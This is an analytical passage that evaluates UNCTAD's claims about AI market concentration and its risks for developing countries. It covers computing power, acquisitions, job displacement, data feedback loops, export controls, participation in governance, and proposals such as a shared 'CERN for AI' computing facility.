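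A lag of a few months is small next to a fourteenfold difference between the largest data centres, which suggests that UNCTAD's hardware figures better indicate who can serve AI to hundreds of millions of people than who can build a good model. Hardware may also become less of an obstacle for China. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, reports in *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to be used to train them.

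So far, open-weight models have added companies but few countries to the group of leading developers. Developers elsewhere can adapt GLM or Kimi, which may be very useful to poorer countries, but they start from a model that a Chinese company chose to release. Poleg added up the computing power used to train the notable models in Epoch AI's database up to August 2026 and found that the United States and China account for nearly all of it at the frontier.

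## How could concentration harm developing countries, and what does UNCTAD propose?

UNCTAD argues that concentration could hurt countries outside the leading group in four ways. Their own AI companies may never grow, low wages may stop attracting work, the leaders may get further ahead as they collect more data, and foreign companies and governments may make decisions that these countries have to accept. Such decisions are already being made. The loss of low-wage work could do the most damage, but it is still mostly a forecast. UNCTAD's remedies would mainly help countries use AI. The one that would reduce concentration most, a shared computing facility, is still only a proposal.

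### Buying or outspending rivals

A dominant firm can use its profits to buy promising start-ups, or to hire the people who might have founded them, so that potential rivals disappear or never emerge. UNCTAD's examples are Alphabet's purchase of the British AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014, Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, which began in 2019, and Microsoft's purchase of the speech software company Nuance Communications for more than $18 billion in 2022.

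These deals show that large firms can buy expertise, but not that doing so prevented competition. OpenAI became one of the leading AI developers, though it still depends on larger companies for computing power. None of the three companies came from a developing country, so the claim that such deals hold back start-ups in countries like Kenya or Peru is an inference.

The report's chapter on international policy, UNCTAD's *Global collaboration for inclusive and equitable AI* (2025), puts global industry spending on AI at over $340 billion in 2021. UNCTAD compares this with $1.5 billion from US government agencies, excluding the Department of Defense, and $1.1 billion from the European Commission. The comparison exaggerates the gap because it sets a whole industry against only two public funders. UNCTAD puts Chinese state support for AI firms at $210 billion over ten years, far more than either.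 The movement of researchers into industry is better evidence of the imbalance. The share of new AI PhDs from North American universities who went into industry rose from 21 per cent in 2004 to 70 per cent in 2020, and universities in poor countries have even less chance of matching what those companies pay.

New firms also depend on very few suppliers. UNCTAD says Nvidia has 90 per cent of the market for graphics processors, but its source, Jon Peddie Research, counted graphics cards for PCs. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) provides better evidence. According to the panel, a single company has at least 80 per cent of the world market at several steps in the supply chain: Nvidia in designing AI chips, TSMC in making the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML in the machines that print them.

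### Replacing workers

UNCTAD cites *Power and Progress* (2023), a book by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, for the claim that companies tend to direct AI towards replacing workers instead of making them more capable, because they have a commercial incentive to do so. That would erode the advantage of low wages, so factories and call centres would have less reason to move to poorer countries. UNCTAD cites a 2021 paper by Korinek, Schindler and Stiglitz for this effect, and warns that developing countries could lose much of what they have gained in recent decades.

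The evidence on the first step is mixed. UNCTAD describes a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues of a US outsourcing company with customer service agents in the Philippines and elsewhere. An AI assistant raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 14 per cent. The newest and least skilled agents, the kind of workers thought to be at risk from AI, gained most, and they stayed more productive even when the software was down.

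But a company whose agents solve 14 per cent more problems needs about 12 per cent fewer agents for the same number of calls, so whether jobs disappear depends partly on whether demand grows. According to the study, such tools also give firms a reason to hire less skilled people at lower wages.

The United Nations panel reports a relative fall of roughly 15 per cent in employment among US workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, but almost no effect in Denmark. Both are rich countries, so these results are weak evidence of how AI affects employment in Bangladesh or Ghana.

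UNCTAD also uses estimates by Cazzaniga and colleagues that 33 per cent of jobs in advanced economies have high potential for automation, compared with 24 per cent in emerging economies and 18 per cent in low-income ones. By these estimates, poorer countries have more time to prepare, but the estimates cover only jobs that already exist in each country. If a company automates its factory in Germany and therefore never opens one in Ethiopia, the jobs Ethiopia would have gained are not counted. Korinek and colleagues had this kind of loss in mind, and UNCTAD has no measure of it.

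### More users, more data

A popular AI model attracts users, and their activity produces data that the developer can use to improve the model and attract more users. A latecomer starts with few users and a weaker product. UNCTAD presents this loop as a barrier to entry and cites supporting research from before the current AI boom. Andrews and colleagues (2016) found that new technology was spreading more slowly than it used to, and Berlingieri and colleagues (2020) found that the gap in productivity growth between leading and lagging firms was especially large in digital industries.

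In its chapter on international policy, UNCTAD also argues that AI spreads unusually fast, noting that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. Both claims can be true, because anyone with an internet connection can try a chatbot in minutes, while a firm may need years to reorganise its work around one.

The loop does not seem to shut out every latecomer. Chinese developers have come within months of the US leaders, but they had a huge home market to learn from, which a company in Senegal lacks.

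The effect on languages is easier to observe. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but AI development and testing cover only a small fraction of them, according to the United Nations panel. Over 1,000 languages now have enough speakers, digital use and data for AI systems to include them properly. The panel also reports that models are more likely to produce unsafe answers in languages with little machine-readable text, so some users already get a worse and less safe product.

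### Decisions made elsewhere

A country that relies on foreign AI in its hospitals, banks or schools is vulnerable if the supplier, or the supplier's government, changes the price, the rules or the terms of access. UNCTAD points out that large countries can try to regulate the companies, but small ones may lack the institutions and economic weight to do so. It illustrates the risk with the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024. The incident was an accident and did not involve AI, but it shows how widespread the effects of one supplier's mistake can be.

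A closer example is China's proposal of 16 October 2026 to control exports of 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A government ministry abroad could therefore keep using such a model online, but its supplier might need a licence to install it in the ministry's own data centre. The controls would apply to the arrangement that gives the customer more independence. Technology already public through open-source releases is exempt.

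The US measure took effect on 19 November. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month. The rule affects data centres in third countries, whose governments had no say in it.

It could also affect countries that host no such data centres. Unnamed sources told The Business Times in November that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the open-weight Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. Developers in poorer countries who build on Kimi would then also wait longer for new models. The dependence exists, but it is too early to say how much harm either measure will do.

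### Gaining from AI that others built

The main reply to UNCTAD is that countries can benefit from AI they did not build. Open-weight models strengthen this argument because, as the United Nations panel notes, users can keep sensitive data local and the producer cannot withdraw the model. It also keeps getting cheaper to match the leading models of a year or two ago.

Tumaini, an app from the International Centre for Tropical Agriculture in Colombia, identifies five diseases and one pest of banana plants from photographs with over 90 per cent accuracy, and it works offline. It had only about 10,000 downloads across 15 countries when UNCTAD described it, so a good tool does not necessarily reach many farmers. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease that diabetes can cause. The panel adds that this worked together with an existing care network, which made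 sure that patients got treatment.

A randomised trial in Sierra Leone offers stronger evidence that a country can benefit from AI without an AI industry of its own. Google DeepMind reported in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026) that eight weeks of teacher-led lessons with its Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations. That gain would move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 60th percentile, and is more than a year of typical progress.

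But the stronger pupils gained most, so the tutor could widen gaps within a classroom while narrowing the gap between countries. Google both supplied the tutor and published the result. The trial measured what pupils gain while they have the tutor, so it doesn't show what a school system would do if Google later raised the price or withdrew it.

AI use is also uneven. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, but the panel finds that adoption in the global South lags far behind the North. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said in July 2026 that a third of humanity was still offline, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). An open-weight model is of little use to people without an internet connection or a device to run it on.

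Estimates of the possible gains vary widely. Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes the World Bank as saying that AI could give developing countries a century of development within a decade if they fix gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills. The International Monetary Fund estimates that AI could raise output in sub-Saharan Africa by about 4 per cent over a decade, under the right conditions. That gain, roughly 0.4 per cent a year, would be worthwhile but would not close the gap with rich countries.

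I think the reply is right about adoption but leaves dependence largely unsolved. Open-weight models reduce dependence the most, because a country can keep running a model it already has. The country still needs chips, though, and someone abroad to release the next model.

### Are 118 countries absent from AI governance?

The figure comes from a UN advisory body, which checked in 2024 which countries were party to seven international initiatives:

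- the OECD AI Principles (2019)
- the G20 AI principles (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- the ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- the G7 leaders' statement on the Hiroshima AI Process (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the ministerial statement from the AI summit in Seoul (2024)

The 118 countries, mostly in the global South, took part in none of them. That is about six in ten UN members.

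The count of "absent" countries means less than it seems to. It partly reflects who belongs to the G7, the G20 and the OECD, which have limited membership. A country that signed one declaration also counts as present, however little influence it had. Most of the seven initiatives produced principles or declarations, and only the Council of Europe's work led to a binding treaty.

The sample also leaves out the UN. UNCTAD's policy brief *Global collaboration for inclusive and equitable artificial intelligence* (2025) describes the initiatives as "non-United Nations" ones. UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, and the General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024. Grynspan (2025) said in *UNCTAD16 ministerial roundtable* that the 118 countries "are absent from major global AI governance discussions", but it would be more accurate to say that they had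 no part in seven initiatives led mostly by richer countries.

The figure is also becoming outdated. The UN has since set up a 40-member scientific panel on AI, with eight members from African countries, and in July 2026 it held the first session of a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's report still gives the figure in the present tense.

### What UNCTAD proposes

UNCTAD wants governments to work on infrastructure, data and skills at the same time within their own countries. They could build fast networks and data centres, open up public data, and offer computing power on demand to local firms and universities. Private companies own most on-demand computing services, so UNCTAD suggests that governments form partnerships with them and that several countries negotiate jointly for better terms. These deals would help countries adopt AI but do little to reduce concentration, and might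 increase it, since a government that rents from Amazon or Microsoft becomes another of their customers.

UNCTAD also wants AI companies to disclose more, on the model of the environmental, social and governance reports that many stock exchanges require. A company would assess a system's effects on jobs, rights, safety and the environment before and after release. It would publish how the system works and how it handles data, and auditors would check its reports. Certification would be voluntary at first. Once standards matured, reporting could become compulsory, with fines or limits on deployment for companies that did not comply.

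Small countries would get information they cannot gather themselves, but the companies would keep their market shares. UNCTAD concedes that large firms cope with complex rules more easily than small ones, so badly designed rules could protect the leading firms. Enforcement is another weakness, because a small country's threat to restrict a product means little to a company that can do without that market.

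The most ambitious proposal is a "CERN for AI". CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, lets researchers from around the world use machines that few countries could afford alone. An AI version could be several computing centres in different countries, linked by fast networks. By the rough calculation given earlier, a shared facility with 20,000 to 40,000 H100s would let its members train a substantial model of their own.

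This would spread access to large amounts of computing power more widely, but it would probably not reduce concentration in chipmaking, and the facility might need US export licences to buy chips. UNCTAD does not set out a budget or say how members would divide the computing time, which is likely to be the hardest thing to agree on.

Open innovation means sharing data, code and models through connected collections with common standards. It would let more people build on existing work and develop applications. But large companies can use open data too, and they have more computing power to exploit it. Several of the collections UNCTAD gives as examples belong to such companies, including Microsoft and Amazon. Open-weight models also carry a safety risk, because anyone who can adapt one can remove its safeguards.

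UNCTAD proposes a centre for training modelled on the UN Climate Technology Centre and Network, which gives developing countries technical help and links them to experts. The centre would work alongside regional research hubs and exchanges between developing countries. Over time this could spread talent more widely if people stay after training, and a shared computing facility would give them a reason to stay.

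None of UNCTAD's five main recommendations for international action concerns competition law, the most direct way to stop dominant firms from buying rivals. UNCTAD does note antitrust investigations in the United States, the European Union, India and elsewhere, but developing countries without a large market would have to rely on decisions by these foreign authorities.

### What has happened since

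UNCTAD raised the idea of the shared facility at UNCTAD16, its ministerial conference in October 2025. "Maybe we cannot reproduce the infrastructure needed for AI in every country," Grynspan told ministers, but she said countries could share some of it. UNCTAD's *Harnessing artificial intelligence for inclusive and sustainable development* (2025), the official summary of the discussion, records support for skills, infrastructure and cooperation, and describes existing programmes of countries such as Finland and the Republic of Korea, but records no new money. The conference also adopted the Geneva Consensus, in which 195 countries called for stronger cooperation and practical help for developing countries.

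In UNCTAD's *From divides to dialogue* (2025), a news article on the conference, Tomas Lamanauskas of the International Telecommunication Union says that Africa has less than 1 per cent of the world's data capacity and would need $2.6 trillion in investment by 2030. That is close to the continent's entire yearly output, so the article's figure may be a worldwide estimate rather than one for Africa.

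In its opening statement at the 2026 session of the Commission on Science and Technology for Development, UNCTAD described a growing mandate, including work on data governance, and promised the Commission its full support. UNCTAD announced no funding for AI in the statement.

The scientific panel's preliminary report followed on 1 July. The panel is not allowed to prescribe policy, but it supported part of UNCTAD's reasoning by suggesting that countries may need to form coalitions to pool the computing power, data, money and talent needed to develop AI. The panel's first full report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

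Later that month, Guterres said that more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for a UN-supported network for AI training and cooperation. This is the most concrete step so far, though nomination does not guarantee that a centre will be funded. Global Issues also reported that he would soon present recommendations for a Global Fund for AI, which had no money at that point.

In September, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the UN Security Council that developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". According to Dunya News, Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, said that 128 delegations had raised AI at the UN that year, up from five delegations four years earlier.
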